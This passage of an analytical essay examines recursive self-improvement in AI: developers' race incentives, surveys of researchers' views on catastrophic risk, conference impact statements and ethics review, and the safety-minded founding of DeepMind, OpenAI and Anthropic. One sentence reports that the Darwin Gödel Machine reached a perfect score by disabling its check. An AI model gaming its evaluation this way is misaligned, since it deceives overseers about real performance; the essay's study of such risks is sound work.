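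Whether recursive self-improvement is inevitable also depends on what each developer expects the others to do. In October 2026 the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer attended an AI safety meeting organised by the non-profit FAR.AI. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recalls that some participants thought developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started recursive self-improvement, but each does better by starting. Other participants rejected this description.

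The size of the risk could decide between them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies each value winning at 10 and a catastrophe at −100. If both start building, they are equally likely to win, and the chance of catastrophe is q whether one starts or both do. If the rival has started, a company gains by starting too, because it faces the risk anyway. If the rival holds back, starting is worth 10(1 − q) − 100q, which is positive only if q is below about 9 per cent. Above that, each company would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. So people who think the danger is great, as Clune does, have more reason to work for an agreement and less reason to call the technology inevitable.

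The real world may favor Clune's opponents less than the calculation does, because there are many developers and a single optimist could start alone. His argument is strongest if a careless developer is about to succeed and a careful group can succeed first. Szilard and Rotblat reasoned this way about the German bomb, but the German project turned out to be far behind.

The third reason is that self-improving systems can make AI safer. Clune and his colleagues have built methods that automatically search a model for surprising abilities and failures, which people can then fix. These methods are useful, but they work on existing models and don't require a self-improving superintelligence. Experiments on self-improvement itself have had mixed results. Cheating fell in Weco's system even though nobody was selecting for less of it, while the Darwin Gödel Machine got its perfect score by disabling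 the check.

Conitzer objects more generally to leaving safety research to AI. If people fully automate alignment research, building the AI that does it is the last alignment work they do themselves, and he doubts they could do it well without a clearer idea of what might go wrong. He thinks some automated safety research would be better than none if somebody starts the process anyway, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary".

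Clune's essay shows that he recognised the danger before he raised money for the company, which makes it hard to argue that wider awareness would stop such companies from forming. His concern may still make the company more careful than its competitors. He promises to put safety first and to expand safety work as the technology becomes more powerful, but he does not name a result that would make the company stop, or anyone outside the company who could check.

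### Other start-ups and the conditions for starting

Conitzer also lists Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop as companies in the area. He quotes a safety claim only from Recursive Superintelligence, whose website describes its goal as "safe, self-improving superintelligence". Weco published its measurements of cheating, which give outsiders more information than a promise does, though they cover only one kind of fault.

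Such companies would be easier to judge if people agreed on when it would be acceptable to start recursive self-improvement. At the FAR.AI meeting, Conitzer joined a working group whose task was to list the conditions. One member dropped out because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with proposals, which included fixing weaknesses in computer security, making sure the AI would not send probes across the universe, and deeply understanding how to align more advanced systems with what is good for humanity.

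Conitzer thinks they disagreed because they were imagining different outcomes. Some had in mind a stronger version of today's AI, which mostly stays on computers. Others pictured AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in ways people can follow, or AI whose thinking people could not understand at all. Better computer security might be enough for the first kind of AI but nearly useless against the last. As an ordinary user, he also asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so from a single prompt and then found ways to improve the result. The model was poor, mainly because he had so little computing power.

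## What AI researchers know and fear

Jeff Clune had worried about self-improving AI for a decade before he co-founded a company to build it, while the Absolute Zero researchers discussed the risks of their system only after it wrote something sinister. Cases like these can't show which attitude is more common, and surveys can only partly show it, because most recipients don't respond and small changes to a question can greatly change the answers.

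### How many know the arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked researchers what they believed about AI risk and how well they knew the ideas behind it. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 16 per cent worked in industry. Another 9 per cent were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

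Respondents rated how well they knew eight terms, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Nearly half knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, but only 21 per cent knew instrumental convergence that well. The abstract wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence. Another 16 per cent knew a little about it, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

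Not knowing the term "instrumental convergence" is weaker evidence of ignorance than it looks. Empirical risk minimisation is a textbook principle of machine learning, yet 43 per cent were just as unfamiliar with it. And 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Only 37 per cent knew even a little about the term, so at least 14 per cent accepted something like the idea without knowing the term.

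About 77 per cent of respondents to Field's survey agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the abstract gives 78). But 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, because a fairly small risk can deserve some attention and still get too much, but the overlap means that the 77 per cent includes many people who are not very worried. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, and 42 per cent thought it was too far away to be worth worrying about. Another question found that 35 per cent thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly.

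### A chief worry is not the only worry

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London came to what looks like the opposite conclusion. They invited 99,516 authors of recent AI papers to take a survey in June 2024 and analysed 4,260 of the responses, equal to about 4 per cent of the invitations. The response rate they report, 7.6 per cent, counts everyone who started the survey.

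One of the survey's questions was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, only 3.4 per cent named existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or another irreversible catastrophe. More named malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) or job losses (7.1).

These figures depend partly on how the team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI. Separate categories cover alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0). Together with existential risk these come to 12 per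 cent, more than any single category. That total overcounts catastrophic fears, because some answers fell into several categories and some of these worries are milder. But it may also miss some, since a fear that terrorists would use AI to design a pandemic might well have been sorted under malicious use.

Even if the 3.4 per cent figure is exactly right, it is compatible with Field's 77 per cent. A researcher who gives catastrophe a 10 per cent chance can name misinformation as her greatest worry, because it is already happening, and still agree that her colleagues should be concerned about catastrophe.

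Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the latest survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts carried out the survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10 per cent responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023.

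| Survey | What it asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77 per cent agreed |
| Field | Do people generally overstate those risks? | 43 per cent agreed |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3.4 per cent named existential risk |
| AI Impacts | How likely is extinction or similar disempowerment? | Median of 10 per cent |

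The open-ended question may be the best guide to whether researchers would recognize a danger in their own work, because nobody prompts a researcher whose technique has just started to work. The drug designers in North Carolina would probably have agreed, if asked, that chemists should be concerned about chemical weapons, yet they had never considered that risk in their own software. Few AI researchers think first of extinction, so many might miss a sign of that risk in their own results, even if they would give it a substantial probability when asked.

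### Disputes over the AI Impacts surveys

Only a small part of the AI Impacts surveys is about the intelligence explosion. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked 299 respondents about the argument that, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Nine per cent thought it quite likely that this argument was broadly correct, and another 20 per cent thought it likely. The sampling error on the combined 29 per cent is about five points in either direction. The question was also about speed, not danger, so a respondent could accept the argument and expect good results.

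The news site Cybernews ran a smaller online poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 26 per cent thought recursive self-improvement already existed, and 3 per cent thought it would never happen. Asked whether a self-improving system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30 per cent found this very plausible and 33 per cent somewhat plausible. These figures suggest that belief in recursive self-improvement is now common, but the poll is too small and too different from the AI Impacts survey to show whether views have changed.

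Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that the survey's emphasis on extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

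The wording of a question affects the forecasts people give. In the latest survey, researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not expect AI to be able to automate every occupation until 2098. The two events sound almost the same, and according to Portfolio, it is unclear why the dates are 56 years apart. A 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues found a larger effect. When they gave people examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of nearly a million.

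Grace defends the surveys in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, and half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. About 95 per cent of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people can have left in protest. She points out that the factor of a million comes from a single experiment, and that someone who means one in a million would naturally write 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. Her reply is reasonable about the direction of people's beliefs, but it gives little reason to trust the exact numbers, which she herself calls rough estimates.

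People have also asked whether the survey's results might please its funders. Grace answers that money for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to court funders, and that much of the money goes to respondents, who are paid $50 each to reduce bias. Her answer addresses the suspicion of deliberate distortion, but not the milder complaint that an organisation interested in existential risk will choose to ask about it, and that newspapers will then report the answer as what researchers think about AI.

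A bigger problem is that nine in ten researchers did not respond. In the latest survey, 51 per cent of respondents gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10 per cent chance. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share among those who publish at these venues would be about 34 per cent. If they were three times as likely, it would still be about 26 per cent.

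### Inside the companies and the universities

These surveys mostly reach academics, but the work closest to recursive self-improvement happens at a few companies. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed people from both academia and frontier companies for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and spoke to 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

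Everyone at a frontier company said that people at work regularly discussed recursive improvement. One said that the leaders knew about the worries, raised them on their own and encouraged staff to think about them. The academics had often given the subject little thought. One doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about it, and another said that anyone who brought it up at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher had the impression that academics were afraid of losing their funding.

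The two groups also disagreed about what automating AI research would take. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path through steady improvement of current systems. Academics more often expected to need a breakthrough, for instance in judging which research ideas are good. One former company researcher attributed the difference to experience, since people inside companies had watched confident objections prove false for several years. A professor said that in academia, people who do not criticise look uninformed. More sceptical participants noted that companies have a reason to exaggerate, because they want to impress investors.

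Researchers seem to discuss self-improvement openly mainly at a few companies, mostly in San Francisco and London, that are trying to build very general AI, rather than across industry as a whole. Karanam reports that the share who worried most about existential risk was about the same in industry and academia. In Field's earlier survey, the industry respondents were slightly more inclined than the academics to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, though there were very few of them. Most AI researchers in industry do not work at a frontier company, and an engineer who improves a shop's recommendations may never hear a colleague mention an intelligence explosion. Participants who knew Chinese AI research also reported widespread scepticism there, and one professor described Chinese AI companies as interested mainly in applications.

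Sources differ on how many of the 25 participants thought automated AI research was especially dangerous. According to the abstract, 20 identified it as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites the same interviews but reports that 14 ranked it as a serious or primary risk. That figure comes from a chart that sorts participants by the priority they gave the risk. To make the charts, Field and colleagues had the language model Claude read the transcripts one at a time and assign each participant to a category, with "unsure" as an option. Field separately went through the transcripts by hand for recurring themes and found, in 18 of them, the idea that automated research would amplify all the other risks of AI.

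Field and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at 20. Most likely, the abstract's figure includes everyone who described the risk as grave at some point in the interview, while the chart's includes only those whose overall position put it near the top. Similarly, according to the abstract, 17 participants expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve such systems for internal use, but the corresponding chart shows only ten firmly in that group. By either count, most participants were concerned about the risk (56 or 80 per cent).

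Although participants agreed about the danger, they were split on "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if a system crossed them. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the abstract risk of an intelligence explosion. Several preferred requiring companies to report their progress. One company researcher saw self-improvement as gradual and already under way, which would make it hard to say where a line should go.

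Concern about risk also doesn't necessarily slow a company down. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned in September 2026 and accused both of gambling with people's lives. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first". This is one person's strong opinion, but if he is right about Anthropic, risk awareness is already high there and more of it would achieve little.

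### Whether knowledge leads to concern

The least concerned respondents in Field's survey were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety, and Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of their scepticism. For example, among respondents who knew scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. If reading the arguments caused this difference, teaching them to more researchers would make the field more cautious. But worried people may read more about what worries them, or people may pick up both the terms and the worry from their jobs.

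Knowing about instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was −0.23, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. Squaring it gives about 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief.

A handful of safety researchers could have produced the entire correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that people overstate the risks. They made up 9.3 per cent of the sample, probably only seven people, since the group's averages are all multiples of one-seventh. Their average agreement was 1.57 out of 5, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else, a gap of about 1.45 standard deviations (the usual measure of how much answers vary). Suppose they were also two standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence,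 which is plausible for people who study such things for a living. The differences between the groups would then create a correlation of −0.093 × 0.907 × 1.45 × 2, or about −0.24, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated within each group.

Field also ran an experiment, which is a better test of whether knowledge causes concern. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings: one by Stuart Russell about alignment, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy about technology in general, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, about the near future of AI. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not enough to rule out chance.

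Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage. Comparing two groups of that size after the reading would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Field used a more sensitive method, comparing each person's answers before and after, but the experiment could still have missed a modest effect. It suggests that a short passage rarely transforms a researcher's opinion, but it is weak evidence of what a book or a year of conversations might do.

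AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked a much larger group how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave a median 5 per cent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. AI Impacts uses this to show that the median was not inflated by worried people being more likely to respond, and it is good evidence for that. It also counts against the idea that researchers assign a substantial probability to catastrophe because they have thought about the subject. However, someone who has never considered the question may answer 5 per cent only to acknowledge that anything is possible.

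Researchers' expectations about AI are a more promising explanation. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5 per cent of those who thought AGI was inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not. The sceptics were more likely to worry about hype (10 per cent against 2). Someone who expects very capable AI soon has a reason to worry about it, to read about its dangers and to take a job at a company building it. Bengio's history fits this explanation, since he knew the arguments years before ChatGPT made them seem urgent to him.

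Where researchers work probably affects how concerned they are too, though their concern also affects where they work. The frontier companies encourage their staff to discuss recursive improvement, and interviewees said that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for those companies. At universities, the fear of ridicule may make people say less without changing what they think. Questioning the same researchers every year, rather than a new set each time, could help separate these effects by showing whether their concern rose before or after they read the arguments or changed jobs.

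### Recruiting through safety networks

Researchers who study concern about AI often recruit participants through people who are already concerned. This can bias the results, and the bias can be large when participants select themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example from Harvard, where the audience at a public event answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, their median estimate of existential risk from AI was around 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers in 2023. Self-selection explains only part of the gap, because the audience were not all researchers, the wording differed slightly and more than two years had passed.

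Ten of the interview study's 25 participants came through professional contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers or through other participants' recommendations. Seven more had written papers on automated AI research or the intelligence explosion, and eight came through conference workshops. Before each interview, Field read out a script naming David Krueger as the study's supervisor. Krueger, who later condemned the ICLR workshop on recursive self-improvement, was already well known for his views on AI risk, so sceptics may have been less willing to take part or more guarded when they did.

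Unusually worried contacts would undermine the count of 14 more than the count of 20. If all ten contacts rated the risk as grave, then ten of the other fifteen participants did so by the abstract's count, but only four by the chart's. The true bias is probably smaller, because Field and colleagues asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them. The contrast between companies and universities is less vulnerable to this bias because it rests on what people said about their workplaces. But it could still be overstated if the company staff who agreed to talk were the ones who most enjoyed discussing the subject.

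Field's earlier survey recruited from the fellowship, which may explain its main finding, a link between knowledge and concern. Without the safety researchers, that link might disappear, though the averages would change little. Average agreement that people overstate the risks, for example, would rise only from 3.13 to about 3.3.

Inviting everyone who has published at certain venues avoids this problem but can under-represent people who publish less there. AI Impacts thinks its latest survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies for this reason. More than three-quarters of the respondents in the University College London survey worked at universities or research organisations. The people most likely to build self-improving AI are therefore the hardest to sample fairly, and the best evidence about their views comes from seven interviews.

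## Whether making researchers consider consequences changes their work

Surveys cover researchers' views on AI in general. Since 2020, several conferences and a university grant programme have also required researchers to write about the possible harms of their own projects. Several studies have examined what the researchers wrote, and a few have examined whether the research changed.

### What researchers do when nobody asks

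Before 2020, researchers seldom mentioned harm in their papers. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane and her colleagues annotated 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008–2009 and 2018–2019. According to her thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), only one paper discussed possible negative effects and one other mentioned them. But 71 per cent also didn't mention any social need for the work, which suggests that most authors habitually wrote only about the technical problem, rather than concealing harms they knew about. Some may have thought about harm and left it out because reviewers had little reason to credit them for discussing it.

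Interviews give a better idea of what researchers think about while they work. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities whose applied research could lead to public products. All 20 said that researchers should consider unintended consequences. None did so proactively, though some did when a grant application, an ethics board or a conference required it. Even if the 20 had been a random sample, up to about 14 per cent of such researchers could still be considering consequences routinely without being required to, but this is clearly not normal practice.

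Some of them relied on their university's ethics board, but those boards protect participants in experiments, and American rules bar the boards from considering wider effects on society. Others assumed that research meant to do good was unlikely to do harm, much as the drug designers in North Carolina had.

Thirteen of the 20 described how an unintended consequence had affected a later decision, and three of those had ended a project or dropped an idea. They usually reacted after something had gone wrong. One doctoral student changed her research topic after reading Reddit comments about a video of her work. In another case, a supervisor turned down a student's idea because people could misuse it. This is one of the few cases in these studies where someone stopped a project before it began, and it took only a conversation with a more experienced colleague.

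### From impact statements to a checklist

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring every paper to include a section on its broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers and classed about 10 per cent as opt-outs, such as "Not applicable". The figure was 25 per cent for theoretical papers, though the conference had told theorists they could opt out. The average statement was 169 words long, and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337.

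The requirement made researchers write about the effects of their work far more often, but it did less to make them consider harm. The average statement used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. This measure is crude, but it fits what readers of the statements found. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), which analysed a sample of 300 statements, quotes researchers who declared that their work put no one at a disadvantage. Others repeated the conference's own wording for having nothing to report.

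Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethical concerns. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a pool of ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that their authors revise the impact statements or remove problematic data. The ethics review therefore influenced what was published, though researchers whose papers were rejected could still continue the research and submit it elsewhere.

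The next year's programme chairs replaced the separate statement with a list of questions about responsible research, including whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) announced the change. Ashurst and colleagues report that the chairs made it because authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. The new form was also easier to satisfy, because NeurIPS told authors that answering "no" or "n/a" would generally not be grounds for rejection.

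Authors soon found standard answers. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) answers the question about impact by stating that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML, another large conference, offers authors almost exactly this sentence to use when they have nothing particular to discuss. It may well be a fair answer for a paper on the mathematical foundations of learning. But researchers could give it after thinking hard about harm or without thinking about it at all, and a reader cannot tell which.

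### What happened to flagged papers

A harder test is whether researchers act on a concern once the person who raised it no longer has power over them. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) could examine this at ICLR because the conference publishes reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. The team found 2,498 submissions that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns between 2022 and 2026, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. They searched for later public versions, read each possible match and kept 446 pairs. They then compared the two versions in each pair on the parts of the research that the reviewer had objected to.

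Of the 446 cases, 217 (49 per cent) showed no relevant change. In 153 (34 per cent), the authors had mainly changed how they described the problem, and in the remaining 76 (17 per cent), they had changed their methods or procedures. Some had removed identifying details from data or restricted access to it, and others had added safety tests or obtained consent.

It is hard to say how many of these 76 changes the flags caused, because some authors might have made them anyway and the study had no comparison group of similar papers without flags. On the other hand, Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not count projects abandoned because of a flag. They could not confirm a later version of another 1,411 flagged papers. Most of these probably failed for ordinary reasons or appeared somewhere the search missed. But if authors dropped only 5 per cent of them because of the flag, that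 would be about 70 projects, nearly as many as the 76 that changed.

The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions from the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern, so a new set of reviewers might never mention it. Only three of the 25 researchers invited agreed to an interview, and one described peer review as closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research. Authors have usually finished their experiments by the time a reviewer sees the paper, so changing the method means repeating them. Nishi and colleagues therefore recommend an earlier ethics review. They also want conferences to make authors disclose previous flags when they resubmit.

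### Asking before the money arrives

Since 2020, Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review has required researchers who apply for certain grants to describe the main risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. A panel from several disciplines comments on the statement, may point out further risks, and works with the researchers on their plans. The researchers receive no money until they complete the process. If the panel thinks the remaining risks outweigh the benefits, it tells the funder.

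The Stanford Ethics and Society Review reports from its first-year evaluation that 58 per cent of researchers felt the process had influenced the design of their project (95 per cent confidence interval: 37 to 77 per cent), and all were willing to go through it again. The first year covered 41 proposals. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, put the total at more than 160 proposals, for over $67 million of research, in a letter to the US National Science Foundation.

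Those intervals imply that about 26 people answered and about 15 of them reported an influence. "Influenced the design" could mean anything from choosing a different data set to adding a meeting with patients. The review's own staff helped to run the evaluation, and the respondents might need its approval for their next grant. So the 58 per cent is weaker evidence than the 17 per cent from ICLR, for which Nishi and colleagues compared the research itself. There are good reasons to expect early review to work better than late review, but the two figures don't show that it works three times as well.

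The process helped one team that had proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. By working through the examples of risks on the Stanford form, the researchers saw that somebody could use the algorithm to design poisons. They promised to publish its intended uses and to monitor how people used it. The panel thought a tool so attractive to malicious users needed stronger measures. The team then consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel, which began work on its own guidelines for the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

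Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had used its models for years before it considered the same danger, while the Stanford team considered it when the project was still a proposal. The panel sought better safeguards and did not try to end the project.

### Researchers inside companies

Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, interviewed 25 researchers with experience at 12 technology companies. The researchers described pressures that a form alone would not remove. One junior researcher had thought about how people, especially those under 18, might misuse a face-swapping algorithm, but kept quiet because the manager was excited and the researcher didn't want to be a "buzz killer". Another said earlier layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged people from raising such problems. Many thought product teams should deal with the effects of research,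 since those teams decided how to use it.

Deng and colleagues then designed a questionnaire of 16 questions with help from these researchers and 16 specialists. They asked 15 research interns at one large company to apply it to their current projects for a week. The interns spent an average of 81 minutes on it. Twelve agreed that it had convinced them, or further convinced them, that they should consider the possible harms of their work. One had believed that a tool for blind people could have no bad effects, but found several while answering the questions and planned to change the design.

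All 15 would recommend the questionnaire to other researchers, but only seven agreed they would use it again themselves. One intern found it useful but too long to do voluntarily unless, for example, the team was going to discuss it in a meeting. The study recorded what interns thought at the end of one week, so it cannot show whether the planned redesign happened.

### Boilerplate and learning

Critics of compulsory reflection say it produces boilerplate, and the stock sentences in impact statements support this criticism. The people interviewed by Do and colleagues called the statements "superficial", and one said researchers should think about consequences while designing a study, but a statement makes them do so while writing it up. Authors who want a paper accepted also have a reason to play down harm. Boilerplate could even do damage if it lets researchers feel they have dealt with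 a question they have barely considered.

Supporters reply that people need time to learn. Ashurst and colleagues point out that 2020 was the first year of the requirement, when authors had little guidance and few examples to follow. They also note that some authors did investigate the ethical problems thoroughly. Stanford's reviewers think repeated coaching teaches researchers to notice risks in later projects. This is plausible, since Yudkowsky thought just spending time on the problem had taught him about it.

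There is little evidence of such learning so far. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) concludes that these requirements have raised awareness but that researchers are still far from making social considerations a substantive part of their work. The concessions that disappeared between versions of ICLR papers suggest that many authors were trying to satisfy a reviewer and had not changed their minds. A proper test would be to follow the same researchers over several projects, some with the requirement and some without, and check whether they noticed more problems on their own.

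None of these studies shows that a requirement to consider consequences ended a whole line of research. The strongest results are changes to methods in a minority of projects. Katarzyna Adamala did give up her goal of making a mirror cell, but only after studying the risks in much more depth than an hour spent filling in a form would allow.

### Whether the questions would catch a self-improving system

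Most of these tools cover familiar harms. The ethics guidelines that NeurIPS (2021) published with its first checklist have researchers consider whether their data contain personal information or biases against protected groups. A recent version of the checklist, reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), lists disinformation, fake profiles, surveillance, unfair decisions, privacy and security as examples of harm, but not loss of control over a system. The closest item is a suggested safeguard, monitoring how a system learns from feedback over time.

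In the checklist, NeurIPS also asks foundational researchers to point out a harmful application if their work has a direct path to it. But a technique for self-improvement could do most of its harm indirectly, through later systems that other people build with it. NeurIPS has even told researchers that they need not mention that a general method for optimising neural networks could help people train deepfake models faster. An engineer who found a way for AI to speed up its own training could reasonably think that this exemption applied to her.

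Stanford's panels have a similar gap. The risks they most often find are bias (in 80 per cent of projects), deliberate misuse (61 per cent), worsening inequality (60 per cent) and loss of privacy (45 per cent), followed by faulty tools, the exclusion of affected communities and user error. The panels prefer to examine a technology in the setting where people will use it, so for a cancer test they asked whether insurers might use the results to refuse claims. A method for improving research agents has no such particular setting. Perhaps few Stanford applicants have proposed such work, though, in which case the list is weak evidence of how the panels would treat it.

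In the trial by Deng and colleagues, an intern who worked on the theory of reinforcement learning found that most of the questions about impact did not apply to the project. The intern wrote the shortest of the 15 responses, 147 words in 25 minutes, but still planned to use the questionnaire for future projects. One of the researchers they had interviewed saw no need to consider social effects because the results were tools for other researchers, as self-improving AI also is at first.

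A general question can still bring out a concern that a researcher already has. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) studies systems that build libraries of tools for their own later use. Its checklist answer says that no immediate harm is expected, but refers readers to a discussion of precautions for future research on self-improving systems. The researchers evidently knew of the issue already. But few of the researchers in Field's survey knew much about instrumental convergence, and a blank space for "negative impacts" would probably not lead many of those unfamiliar with it to the idea.

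Conferences could easily add specific questions, such as whether a system's improvements help it make further improvements, and what result would lead the researchers to stop. The examples on the Stanford form suggest that this might work. Researchers can at least try to answer the first question by measurement, as Weco did with its ignition test.

But a question about consequences affects only researchers who submit something, such as a paper or a grant application. Researchers at companies told Deng and colleagues that discussions of harm often began when a project was about to become part of a product. A company that uses a self-improving system only to speed up its own research may never launch it as a product, publish a paper on it or apply for a grant. Many of the researchers whom Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed expected companies to keep their most capable research systems for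 internal use.

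## Companies founded out of concern about AI

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic knew the arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe before they started their companies, and some of them gave this danger as a reason for starting one. So r, the chance that developers recognise the danger in time, was about as high at these companies as it is likely to be anywhere. Their record is therefore mainly evidence about a, the chance that people who recognise a danger do enough about it.

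### What the founders wrote

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had discussed the dangers of superintelligence at the end of his 2008 doctoral thesis. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. The founders met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly insisted on an ethics board as part of the deal.

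Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A few days later he proposed regulations, including a rule that self-improving software should need human intervention before each new round of improvement. That May he told Elon Musk in an email that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI that December. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI first, and to help that project instead.

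Szilard reasoned about Germany in 1939 much as Altman and Musk later reasoned about Google. But Google already owned DeepMind, whose co-founder had ranked AI as the century's greatest risk. Altman and Musk shared that worry, but this did not lead them to trust the people who were ahead.

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 statement, the company said it expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and was not confident that this would go well. It argued that some safety research is possible only on the most capable models, so a safety-minded company has to build them. It also said it trained the first version of its model, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

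Companies use statements of concern about AI to recruit staff and reassure the public, so these statements are weak evidence on their own. Legg's interview and Altman's email are better evidence, because Legg spoke before the subject was fashionable and Altman was writing privately. Neither shows that worry was the only motive. All these founders also wanted to build something remarkable, and wanting to do so safely gave them a respectable reason to start.

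### Plans to automate AI research

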